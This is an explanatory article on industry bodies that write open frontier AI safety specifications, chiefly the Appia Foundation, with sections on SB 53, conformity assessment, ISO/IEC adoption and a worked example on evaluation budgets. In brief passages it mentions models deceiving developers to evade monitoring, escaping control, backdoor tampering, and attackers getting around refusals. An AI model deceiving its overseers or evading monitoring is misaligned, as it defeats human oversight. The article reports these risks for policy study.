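# Industry-led open standards bodies for frontier AI safety

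## What is an open standards body for frontier AI safety?

An open standards body for frontier AI safety is an organisation in which companies that build, sell or use advanced AI write shared technical requirements for its safety and publish them for anyone to use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. The clearest example so far is the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and ten other companies as initial members. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that looks after shared software, including the Linux operating system, and Appia's members use a form of organisation that software companies developed for sharing code.

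Governments, official standards committees and individual AI companies also write safety requirements. Their documents have similar names but differ widely in who writes them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

### Specifications, standards, laws and company frameworks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a technical specification as a document that sets out the technical requirements a product, process, service or system has to meet. Any company or group can write one. Under the regulation, a specification becomes a standard when a recognised standardisation body adopts it for repeated use, and following it remains voluntary. At the international level, the European Union recognises only three such bodies: the International Telecommunication Union, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organisation for Standardisation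 (ISO). Appia is not one of them, so under European law its members write specifications rather than standards. More loosely, people also call a specification a standard once most of an industry uses it as a common reference, whoever wrote it.

Unlike standards, laws are compulsory. The American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) takes this distinction from a World Trade Organization agreement, under which standards are voluntary and "technical regulations" are mandatory, and notes that people often confuse the two.

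One simple safety rule is that a developer should test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. California's *SB 53* (2025) puts a version of this into law. It requires developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish, no later than the release of each new model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers that break the law face civil penalties. But the law lets developers choose the tests and the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. The European Union's AI Act goes further towards common methods. Its *Article 55* obliges developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it names no particular protocol, so somebody else has to write one.

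The California law, SB 53, leaves each developer to decide in its own safety framework which capabilities to test for and what result would delay a release. The law defines such a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks"; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example. Large developers must follow the framework they publish, but they can change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company's framework doesn't bind other developers, so a rival can run different tests under different conditions and have an equal claim to call its own model tested.

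A specification would settle those conditions, so that two laboratories running the test on the same model would get comparable results. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI lists what a report on a frontier test increasingly needs to disclose: which system the testers examined, what tools it could use, what software ran the test, how the testers tried to draw out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. Rewriting that list as requirements would be the start of a specification. One requirement might read, "The tester shall give the model the same tools that paying customers will have." If ISO and IEC then adopted the text unchanged, it would be an international standard.

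None of these documents shows that anyone ran the test properly. Showing that requires conformity assessment. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes this as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. The assessor first identifies the object of conformity, the exact thing under assessment, and gathers evidence about it by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then decides whether the evidence is good enough and, if it is, issues an attestation, a formal statement that the object meets the requirements. Later checks keep the attestation valid, and accreditation is the check on the assessors.

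NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* distinguishes assessment by a first party (usually the supplier), a second party (usually the buyer or user) and a third party, which is independent of both and has no interest in their dealings. Governments also assess conformity when they enforce regulations. If OpenAI checks its own testing, that is first-party assessment. A bank that checks before it buys is a second party, and an independent laboratory is a third.

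The difference between a test and an attestation is easy to miss in AI because much of what developers call evaluation is exploratory. Researchers try to find out what a model can do, with no fixed requirement for it to pass or fail. The results are often valuable, but they cannot establish conformity until someone has written down what counts as passing. It also matters what is being assessed. A developer could pass an assessment of its testing process by running the right tests in the right way, even if those tests showed that its model was dangerous. Carnahan and Phelps similarly note that a standard covering the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not of its heating element cannot give anyone confidence in the pot.

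Passing an assessment is also different from obeying the law. The Appia Foundation describes conformity with its specifications as "a technical result, not a legal status", and leaves each legal system to decide whether that result satisfies a legal duty.

### Frontier safety practices

A frontier safety practice is something a frontier developer does to find or reduce severe risk. California's SB 53 calls such a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a proxy for capability.

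Capability testing is meant to find out whether a model can do such things. Developers do much of it themselves, and some also bring in outsiders. OpenAI, for example, has worked with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and reports that their findings led it to improve its systems.

Safeguards against misuse keep people from using a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, screen what users type and what the model produces, and close the accounts of people who repeatedly attempt misuse. Writing a requirement for these safeguards is harder than it sounds. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish a performance standard for water pipes, which sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and a way to test it, from a design standard, which sets the gauge of copper and the diameter. They recommend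 performance standards where possible because these leave manufacturers free to find better designs. A design standard for safeguards would tell developers to install a particular kind of filter. A performance standard would require the safeguards to withstand skilled attackers for a stated time, which is closer to the actual goal but requires a test as reliable as the one for pipes.

Securing model weights means protecting them from theft and tampering. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from both their own staff and outsiders.

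Incident reporting means telling an authority when something has gone wrong. A developer in California has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include harm that has already happened. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists incident reporting among the duties of developers of the most advanced models.

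The leading developers began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to. In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged this voluntary practice but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A shared specification is one possible way to make reporting more consistent, but it would not help if every developer's practice were inadequate in the same way.

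### The AI supply chain

The AI supply chain, which the Linux Foundation and some others call the value chain, runs from computing power to the end user of a finished product. Chip makers and cloud providers supply the computing power, which model developers use to train models. Integrators build a model into a product or service, adding their own data, instructions and tools, and deployers use that product in a bank, a hospital or a factory. For example, a lender that screens loan applications with AI may have bought the tool from a software firm, which pays a developer for access to a model that runs on another company's cloud. One company can also fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, rents out cloud computing, trains models and sells products that contain them. Testing firms and insurers assess these companies' work from outside the chain.

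Model developers are responsible for most frontier safety practices. The duties in SB 53 also fall on companies that train frontier models, not on the software firm or the lender. But integrators and deployers can introduce risks too. An integrator may connect a model to tools that the developer never tested it with, and a deployer may use it for decisions that neither of them anticipated. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers*, security guidance for one role in the chain, limits each company's independent assessment to the components, processes and data under its own responsibility. This division is workable, but someone still has to be responsible for how the components behave together.

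### Why the companies chose an open-source foundation

An open-source foundation is a non-profit that manages the legal rights, money and rules for work that competing companies develop together in public. It can make those companies less dependent on whichever of them created the work. For example, while Anthropic owned the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI systems to connect to outside tools and data, any competitor that built on it depended to some extent on Anthropic's goodwill. About a year after releasing the protocol, Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project. In DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*, Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, calls it a "neutral home" for such work.

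A foundation's main attraction is neutral ownership, but it has other benefits. Members pay into a common budget, so no company has to finance work that its rivals use for free. They work in public, which lets outsiders find mistakes. They also agree in advance on intellectual property, which matters as much for a specification as for code, because a specification can describe a method that one of the companies drafting it has patented. Without an agreement, that company could wait until the whole industry followed the specification and then demand royalties.

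Companies used to sharing code met these problems again when they tried to write specifications together. According to the *About* page of the Joint Development Foundation (JDF), the idea for it came from David Rudin, a Microsoft lawyer whose job included setting up agreements among several companies for joint code and specifications. The negotiations took years because the parties had no common terms to start from, and the technical work had to wait. JDF launched in 2015 to supply those terms. It advertises a "consortium in a box", which gives a new group non-profit status, template agreements and a choice of intellectual property policies, and lets it collect money and hold copyrights without setting up its own company.

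JDF joined the Linux Foundation a few years later. In *Going Beyond Source Code in 2021* (2021), the Linux Foundation explained that this would let projects start quickly under standard rules and produce specifications that open-source programmers would be free to implement. As a JDF project, Appia began with most of this structure in place. It may also have a route to formal recognition, since TechNewsWorld's *Linux Foundation Joins Ranks of International Standards Submitters* reports that JDF was approved to submit specifications to the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology.

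A non-profit need not be a charity. The Joint Development Foundation describes itself and the Linux Foundation as 501(c)(6) organisations, the American tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Such organisations exist to serve their members' common interests, and the neutrality they offer is neutrality between members. The trade-press article *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* argues for a neutral host on the grounds that a large vendor setting up the body alone would probably have produced a framework to suit itself. That gives Google a good reason to prefer a foundation to a body that Microsoft controls. It helps people outside the membership less, because even rivals may all prefer undemanding requirements.

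Safety specifications also differ from code in a way that the foundation model does not address. Programmers usually find out fairly soon whether shared code works, because they run it, but products can pass a weak safety specification and people may discover the weakness only after an accident.

### OpenAI's claim

In a statement that the Linux Foundation published at the launch, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said Appia "can help translate emerging frontier AI practices into open specifications and technical standards". She said that developing them in the open, as the Linux Foundation does with software, allows "greater speed, transparency, and accountability", and that the work strengthens safety "across the AI supply chain". She was describing what Appia could achieve, and its members were still drafting their specifications after the launch.

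Turning practices into specifications is the most modest of these ambitions, because it requires only that someone can write down a laboratory's methods precisely enough for others to follow and check. But it doesn't quite match the Appia Foundation's account of its own work. Appia starts from the standards of ISO, IEC and similar bodies and turns them into criteria that an assessor can apply, whereas O'Leary starts from what the laboratories do. In OpenAI's longer account, Appia both translates existing standards and makes developers' practices workable across companies, countries and the supply chain. Appia may achieve its own aims while including little frontier practice.

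Speed, transparency and accountability are relative, and O'Leary did not say what she was comparing Appia with. She may have had the official committees of ISO and IEC in mind. Appia could also be compared with legislation, or with companies each writing their own framework, which is surely faster than any committee. These qualities can also conflict, since a group that publishes every draft and answers every objection will usually take longer.

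The claim about safety is much stronger than the other two and does not follow from them. For it to be true, the specifications would have to require measures that reduce risk, companies would have to follow them even when doing so cost money or delayed a release, and the effect would have to reach integrators and deployers who had no part in the original testing. O'Leary also expected the work to give governments, businesses and the public "greater confidence" in advanced AI. That is a separate outcome and easier to achieve, since a certificate that buyers trust will raise their confidence whether or not the system has become safer.

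## Which bodies exist, and what have they produced?

### The Appia Foundation's members

The Linux Foundation launched Appia on 17 June 2026 with thirteen members from most parts of the AI supply chain. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft develop models and sell access to them, and Arm designs processors. Six members mainly use AI in their own products and services: Ericsson in mobile networks, Mastercard in payments, and Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens in industrial and electrical equipment. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia sells software for complying with AI rules, and Armilla AI insures companies against losses from AI.

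Nemko Digital (2026), Nemko's AI business, treats this breadth as a sign that the project is serious. The breadth should at least help with general compliance, since model developers working alone might ask for evidence that a factory or a bank could not use. For frontier safety, which model developers take part matters more. The initial members do not include Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Anthropic and Amazon have joined similar industry bodies, so a general dislike of such bodies probably doesn't explain their absence. If Appia's members wrote a specification for testing dangerous capabilities, several companies with very capable models would have had no part in writing it and might see little reason to follow it.

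The launch statements also give little sign that frontier safety attracted most of the members. Twelve of the thirteen supplied a comment for the Linux Foundation's announcement, and only OpenAI's mentions frontier AI. Google's comes closest among the rest, referring to "global AI safety standards". Other members wrote about regulation, customers' trust or the confusion that competing frameworks cause. Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, spoke of AI systems that make decisions about people's loans, jobs and children's schools. A specification that prevented harmful mistakes in those decisions might do nothing to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

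Armilla's reasons for joining are more specific. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how a system could fail, under what conditions, how often and at what cost. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, argues that the usual evidence about AI does not provide this information. Scores on standard benchmark tests rarely capture how a system behaves in everyday use, and a written governance policy does not establish how a model fails or changes over time. Criteria that satisfied an insurer would therefore have to go well beyond checking that a company has the right documents. They would still reflect the losses that insurers cover, which may not include the most extreme ones.

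### What Appia's members plan to write

Appia's members want to fill a gap between general rules and checks of particular systems. For example, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, but an assessor judging one company's hiring tool needs more detailed guidance on which part of the tool to examine, what evidence to collect and what result is good enough.

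Appia divides its planned specifications into two layers. In the first, Requirements and Guidance, members state what a company has to do. In the second, Assessment Enablement, they explain how an assessor checks whether the company has done it. For example, if an employer uses AI to sort job applications, the first layer might require the employer to keep checking whether the tool rejects qualified applicants from some groups more often than others. The second layer would specify which records the assessor should request, how many applications to sample, and how large a difference counts as a failure. Without the second layer, two assessors could apply the same requirement to the same tool and reach opposite verdicts.

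Neither layer is useful until everyone involved agrees on the object of conformity. Nemko Digital distinguishes four objects: the language model, the layer that adapts it, its integration into a business system, and the configuration a customer deploys. These often come from different companies. A certificate for the model alone would not cover an employer's decision to let it reject applicants automatically. The specifications are meant to give each object a common name and set out which company is responsible for it, so that a buyer can tell what a certificate covers. Each company would provide evidence only for its own part and could reuse its suppliers' evidence for the rest.

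The Linux Foundation says assessors could evaluate processes as well as models, systems and applications. Nemko Digital's example of a criterion concerns how a company manages risk over the life of an AI system. Because this criterion covers a process, meeting it would not show that a particular model is safe.

Conformity with Appia's specifications has no legal status of its own, but Nemko Digital notes that obligations can also come from contracts, sector codes of practice and the expectations of business partners. A bank could therefore require Appia conformity from its suppliers even if no regulator recognised it.

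### What Appia has published

Appia does not appear to have published a specification by early December 2026. At the launch, Nemko Digital said the full white paper and detailed specifications were planned for August, a webinar and a newsletter for September, and a conference or roundtable for October and November. The Linux Foundation's announcement already invited people to read a white paper, so the August version was presumably longer. On 21 July, Dawson still described the specifications as under development. Appia does not seem to have announced any new members or an advisory board since then.

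Missing an August target by a few months would not be unusual. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an earlier project under the same Joint Development Foundation, took about eleven months after its February 2021 launch to release the first version of its specification, and it had a narrower technical problem to solve. Appia was less than six months old in early December. The delay matters mainly because nobody outside the project can yet judge how demanding its criteria are or whether any of them address frontier risks.

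The Linux Foundation promises that Appia's specifications will be publicly available, whereas ISO sells most of its standards. But if an Appia criterion refers to a clause in an ISO standard, a small company might still have to buy that standard to understand what the criterion requires.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation has a far larger body of work. It works on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using other software. The Linux Foundation launched it in December 2025 with three projects: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP); goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for files that give coding agents instructions about a piece of software.

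The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports that its membership grew from 146 organisations at an earlier count to 305 by 22 October 2026. Recent members include the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation. Membership probably grew partly because the foundation took over projects that programmers already used. Companies that depend on MCP have an immediate interest in how it develops. Appia's criteria do not exist yet, so companies considering it have to decide whether they will want them.

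The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) also added four projects on the day it reported its membership, bringing the total to ten. Anthropic contributed Agent Skills, which gives agents new abilities, and OpenAI contributed Open Responses, which lets applications communicate with models from different providers. OpenEnv, from the AI company Hugging Face, provides environments for training and evaluating agents, and Alibaba's OpenSandbox provides places to run agents safely. The older projects include Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to communicate with each other.

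The foundation's work includes the specification for MCP, and a new version came out on 28 July 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes it as a break with earlier versions. MCP is now "stateless", meaning a server does not have to keep a record of its previous exchanges with a client, so a company can spread requests over many machines. Clients can also discover what a server offers without first opening a session, and a new framework allows for extensions.

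Rival companies can evidently maintain a detailed specification together under the Linux Foundation, and do it quickly, which supports part of OpenAI's hopes for Appia. But MCP was already widely used when the foundation received it, and every member gains when more tools work with its products. Companies would have no such commercial reason to adopt a requirement to delay the release of a dangerous model. The foundation's projects mostly concern interoperability, the ability of different companies' products to work together. OpenSandbox comes closer to safety because isolating an agent can limit the damage it does, and MCP's maintainers are working on ways to stop attackers from tricking users into granting access. Neither project sets a maximum level of risk for frontier developers.

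### The security coalitions

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) works on protecting AI systems from attack. Its founders unveiled it at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024, as Silicon Republic reported. OASIS Open, a standards and open-source consortium independent of the Linux Foundation, hosts it. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* names Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the founders, along with security companies such as Chainguard and Wiz. CoSAI therefore began with more of the leading American model developers than Appia did.

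One of CoSAI's first three areas of work was the security of the software supply chain. Google had been extending SLSA, a framework for recording how a piece of software was built and what went into it, to AI models. Such a record helps a company check whether the model it downloaded is the one the developer released. CoSAI's members have since published guidance on other subjects, including how to respond to security incidents that involve AI.

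This work bears on frontier safety because it can help protect model weights and guard against tampering, which could plant hidden behaviour in a model. But a developer could protect its weights perfectly and still release a model that gives dangerous help to anyone who pays for access. CoSAI also mainly offers advice and tools, and companies can choose how much of the advice to follow.

The Linux Foundation hosts the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA started in July 2026 and moved there in September. The alliance is too young to have a record comparable to CoSAI's. In August the foundation also took in TRACE, a specification whose supporters include AMD, Intel and Microsoft. The foundation says TRACE enables "hardware-attested" evidence about AI agents as they run. In such a system, the processor signs a record of what it is running, which makes the record harder for the operator to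 fake.

Such signed records could help Appia's assessors detect when a customer's supplier runs a different version of a model from the one the developer tested. The records would not show whether either version was safe, so somebody would still have to write the tests and decide what counts as passing.

### Labels for media and benchmarks for chatbots

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has the same legal structure as Appia but is closer to a finished product. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded it in 2021 to deal with misleading images and videos. OpenAI now sits on its steering committee, the group of members that directs the project. The C2PA specification sets out how to attach a signed record to a file. The record can show, for example, which camera or AI model produced the file and how someone later edited it. Anyone can read the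 specification for free.

Many companies have adopted C2PA, which is an encouraging precedent for Appia. But the specification only describes how to make and check a label. People can strip the label from a file, and no one can tell from a missing label whether a picture is real. The specification also does not address weapons, serious cyberattacks or loss of control over a model.

MLCommons, founded in 2020 by technology companies and academics, produces benchmarks rather than specifications for companies' conduct. It became known for MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. In December 2024 it released the first full version of AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. The test covers twelve types of hazard, from violent crime and self-harm to weapons capable of mass casualties, and grades each system on a five-point scale.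 MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for practice and keeps others secret, so that developers cannot simply train their models to pass.

Of the work these bodies have published, AILuminate comes closest to a safety requirement that can be assessed, because it has a fixed method and a graded result. It also covers one frontier risk, weapons. However, it measures whether a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a prompt, whereas a capability test measures what the model could do for a determined person who has time, tools and a way around its refusals. A model might score well on AILuminate because it refuses harmful requests, yet still contain knowledge that would be dangerous once someone removed the safeguards.

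### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the body in this group that concentrates on severe risks from the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It admits only companies that develop frontier models, so the banks, manufacturers and testing firms that belong to Appia could not join.

The Forum publishes reports and short briefs on subjects such as testing for biological and cyber capabilities, securing models and writing a safety framework. The reports describe good practice and help developers settle on common terms, but they generally do not set pass marks or give an independent assessor a procedure for deciding whether a company has complied. In 2025 the Forum also announced an agreement under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies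 might not want to publish this information because an attacker could use it.

### How the bodies compare

The table leaves out the Open Secure AI Alliance because its record is short. If a body is still working on its first documents, its entry describes its plans.

| Body and launch year | Who may join | What it writes | Free to read? | Does it cover severe frontier risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
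| Appia Foundation, 2026 | Organisations across the AI supply chain | Criteria for assessing AI models, systems, applications and processes | Planned | Not a stated focus, though OpenAI wants to bring in frontier practices |
| Agentic AI Foundation, 2025 | Companies, research institutions and other organisations | Protocols and software for AI agents | Yes | Mainly interoperability, with some security work |
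| Coalition for Secure AI, 2024 | Companies as sponsors; individuals can contribute to technical work | Security guidance and tools | Yes | Partly, through the protection of models |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Frontier developers | Reports and briefs on safety practices | Yes, except information that members share privately | Yes, this is its main subject |
| Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, 2021 | Organisations that make or handle digital media and related technology | A specification for recording where media came from | Yes | No |
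| MLCommons, 2020 | Companies, universities and other contributors | Benchmarks for speed, safety and reliability | Partly, since some test prompts are secret | Partly, through harmful answers about weapons |

None of these bodies has yet published an open specification that turns frontier safety practices into requirements an outsider can check, which is what OpenAI hopes to get from Appia. Appia intends to write assessment criteria, but most of its members have never trained a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum has members with the relevant experience, though writing such criteria is not its main work. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft belong to both and could bring the Forum's work to Appia as a first draft. Anthropic, Amazon and Meta belong only to the Forum, so their agreement would have to come from outside Appia's working groups.

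Such a draft could also go to bodies other than Appia. OpenAI takes part in the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI and in a consortium led by NIST. It also contributes to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's basic protocols, and to the FIDO Alliance, which develops ways to log in without passwords. A company with a large policy staff can spread its work over this many groups and may even benefit from doing so, since it can take each proposal wherever it is most likely to succeed. A small testing firm or a university department probably has to pick one or two.

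## How does a laboratory's safety practice become an open specification?

Suppose OpenAI wants every developer to report outside safety tests in the way it recommends. It would first publish the practice and then take it to a working group, whose members would draft a specification. Under the rules of the Joint Development Foundation, which hosts Appia, the draft would go through ballots and patent reviews before it was approved and published for free. Appia's members could stop there or ask ISO and IEC to adopt the specification as an international standard.

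### Publishing the practice

Much of a laboratory's testing practice is know-how. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5, an earlier model, did better in simulated cyberattacks when the software around it condensed the record of previous steps. Testers elsewhere could easily miss this and underestimate the model's capability.

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI put some of this know-how in writing. Evaluators used to ask a model a question and grade the answer. Newer models work through long tasks, so the result also depends on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. OpenAI therefore lists the harness among the things a report should disclose.

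A report should also identify the claim the test is meant to support, because different claims need different harnesses. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest harness that a capable user might plausibly build. To compare two models, they should keep the conditions the same, even if that understates what one of them can do. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack.

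Other groups have published overlapping advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies use outside assessors "where appropriate". A working group would have to replace that phrase because an assessor cannot check it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies, wrote best practices for outside evaluators that build on an earlier NIST document. Appia's members could draw on all of these documents, though some of the advice probably conflicts.

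Publishing a practice doesn't make it repeatable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 90% for sharing its evaluation results but 50% for third-party replication, because the framework did not require anyone outside the company to reproduce the results.

### Drafting, patents and approval

JDF projects adapt their procedures from JDF's templates, so Appia's may differ from those of other projects. The Alliance for OpenUSD (2025), a JDF project for 3D graphics, has published its procedures in full, and they show roughly what a draft must go through.

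The working group starts with a work package, a proposal that sets out the planned document's scope, technical requirements and timetable. A technical advisory committee can comment on it, and the steering committee must approve it. The scope approved at this stage could matter a great deal for frontier safety. If Appia's steering committee approved a work package on what a test report must disclose, a later proposal to limit a model's capabilities would fall outside its scope.

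Members of the working group can then contribute text. OpenAI could circulate its list of disclosures five business days before a meeting, and the group would add it to the draft if nobody objected or a supermajority voted for it. People outside the group cannot contribute unless the steering committee has approved a way for them to do so, such as a feedback agreement. The restriction probably exists because outsiders have not signed the members' patent licensing terms. It also makes it harder for a university researcher to warn the group that a test is flawed.

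The group votes on the draft twice. The preliminary ballot begins once the draft contains everything in the work package, and lasts at least 21 days. Anyone who votes against the draft must propose specific changes. After the draft passes this ballot, the group should not make material changes without good cause, such as a critical fault that programmers find when implementing the specification. The final ballot, on the finished text, lasts at least 14 days.

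A 60-day patent review follows each successful ballot. Members of the working group agree to license their essential claims, the patent claims that anyone following the specification would have to use. During the review, a member can exclude a claim from this agreement by identifying the patent and the part of the draft it covers. An advisory group then has up to 45 days to recommend a response, such as changing the draft to avoid the patented method. The working group rejects late notices, so a company cannot wait to see whether a specification succeeds before withholding its patent.

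The technical committee has another 30 days to comment before the steering committee decides whether to approve the document. If these stages run one after another, the minimum ballot and patent review periods plus this last comment period add up to 185 days, not counting the time spent writing.

### Adoption by ISO and IEC

Until October 2026, JDF could turn a project's specification into an international standard through the publicly available specification (PAS) process. This was a fast track run by JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. JTC 1 approved an outside organisation as a submitter, the organisation sent in a finished specification, and national standards bodies voted on it. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Industry* page, more than 115 standards came about this way.

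Newberry's *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (2023) told JDF projects to expect a process of six to nine months, including a three-month ballot. A project had to supply its text in ISO's format, a file of illustrations and a report explaining the specification to reviewers. The project kept control of the text afterwards. Newberry advised projects to submit only stable specifications that several groups had already implemented, and to avoid sending revisions during a ballot.

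The PAS route has since closed. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that a single adoption process would replace it on 5 October, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) confirmed that JTC 1's separate rules would end on the same date. Under the new rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), an outside organisation asks the relevant committee to accept it as a Recognized Submitter, initially for two years. JDF had the older status and may have to apply again. Appia could also proceed without Recognized Submitter status, because any country that participates in the committee can propose an existing document if its publisher agrees.

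The committee's participating countries first hold a four-week ballot on whether to begin adoption, which requires a two-thirds majority. National bodies then vote on the text over 12 weeks. The text passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

National experts can do little to improve the text during adoption. If their technical comments can wait, the committee keeps them for a later revision and publishes the document as it stands. If the text needs changing immediately, adoption ends, though the document can move to the ordinary drafting process if the submitter chose that option. Experts who found a weak safety test in an Appia specification would have to accept it until a later revision or stop the adoption.

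Adopted documents must also follow the "neutrality principle", under which drafters write requirements that a supplier, a buyer or an independent body could check. If Appia's members wanted to require independent assessors, they would probably need a separate certification scheme.

### OpenChain and SPDX

Two Linux Foundation projects completed the PAS route. One, OpenChain, is a standard for how companies make sure they comply with the licences of the open-source software they use. According to OpenChain's *ISO/IEC 5230* page, more than 100 contributors developed it from 2014 to 2016, and the first public version came out in October 2016. It went to JTC 1 in April 2020 and became an international standard that December. The Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation recognized as an ISO/IEC JTC 1 PAS submitter* (2020) describes OpenChain as JDF's first submission. Companies had been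 able to try the standard for more than three years before it was submitted.

SPDX is a format for listing the components of a piece of software, along with details such as their licences and security flaws. Companies had backed it for more than a decade before it became an international standard, according to the Linux Foundation's *SPDX Becomes Internationally Recognized Standard for Software Bill of Materials* (2021). The Joint Development Foundation (JDF) submitted it in June 2020, according to TFIR's *SPDX 2.2 Is The Second ISO/IEC JTC 1 Submission From JDF*. The ISO/IEC draft (2020) gives voting dates of 8 December 2020 to 2 March 2021, and ISO/IEC published the standard on 24 August 2021 (ISO/IEC, 2021). The process took about 14 months, compared with eight for OpenChain. SPDX's much greater length may explain part of the difference, since Newberry notes that length affects editing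 time.

The international edition of SPDX has lagged behind the project's own work. It was still based on version 2.2.1 when ISO/IEC (2026) opened a ballot on SPDX 3.0, which also covers AI models and datasets, on 16 March 2026. ISO/IEC priced the draft at 135 Swiss francs, but people don't have to buy it to use SPDX. As mdolan (2021) pointed out in a comment on the news site LWN, the project has always published its own version too.

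A file format like SPDX can go nearly five years between editions because an old list of components can still be accurate, but a dangerous-capability test from 2021 would reveal almost nothing about a current model. SPDX's designers could also choose any reasonable way to write down a licence, as long as everyone then used the same one. Safety testers have less freedom, because a test must actually detect the dangerous ability, and companies can all agree on one that doesn't.

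### A worked example: the testing budget

The budget for an evaluation is one of the easier items in OpenAI's playbook to specify, because software can record most of it. OpenAI wants reports to state the number of attempts, the time and cost, and the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. These can change the result considerably. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget for simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI argues that evaluators should describe such a score as performance at a particular budget, because a larger budget might reveal greater ability.

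The table turns this advice into a small specification. It is the author's illustration, and neither OpenAI nor Appia has proposed this text.

| Part | Author's illustration |
|---|---|
| Requirement | A report shall not present a success rate as the most a model can achieve unless the tester has shown that ten times the token budget would raise it by less than five percentage points. |
| Test procedure | Fix the tasks, scoring rules, tools and harness in advance. Run the tasks at the reported budget and at ten times that budget, with the same number of attempts. Remove broken tasks from both sets and count cheating as failure. Calculate the difference between the success rates and its 95% confidence interval. The report passes if the upper end of the interval is below five points. |
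| Evidence | A dated test plan; the versions of the model and harness; a log of every attempt and its token count; reasons for removing tasks or rejecting apparent successes; and the calculation. |

An assessor could check much of this without repeating the test, by recounting the tokens, rescoring a random sample of attempts and redoing the calculation.

Suppose a model succeeds in 38% of attempts with 10 million tokens and 39% with 100 million. If the tester made 200 attempts at each budget, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8.5 to +10.5 points. The report fails because the larger budget might have raised the success rate by ten points. With 1,600 attempts at each budget, the interval narrows to about −2.4 to +4.4 points and the report passes. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not, so a real specification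 would also need a minimum number of different tasks.

Those 1,600 attempts at the larger budget could use up to 160 billion tokens. A tester who didn't want to pay for them could comply by calling the score a lower bound. That would be honest and would discourage people from treating a low score as proof of safety, but it wouldn't show what the model could do with more resources.

### Thresholds on which experts disagree

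The five-point margin in the example only sets how precise a measurement has to be. Experts can accept the same test results and still disagree about a capability threshold, which is the level of ability considered too dangerous.

Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $100. An attacker who can keep trying would pay $2,000 per success on average. Under a threshold of 50% success, this model would count as safe, although many criminals could afford $2,000. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where possible, because a low success rate can still matter if repeated attempts are affordable. Even with that figure, an expert worried about ordinary criminals would choose a different threshold than an expert who thought only governments had the other skills needed for the attack.

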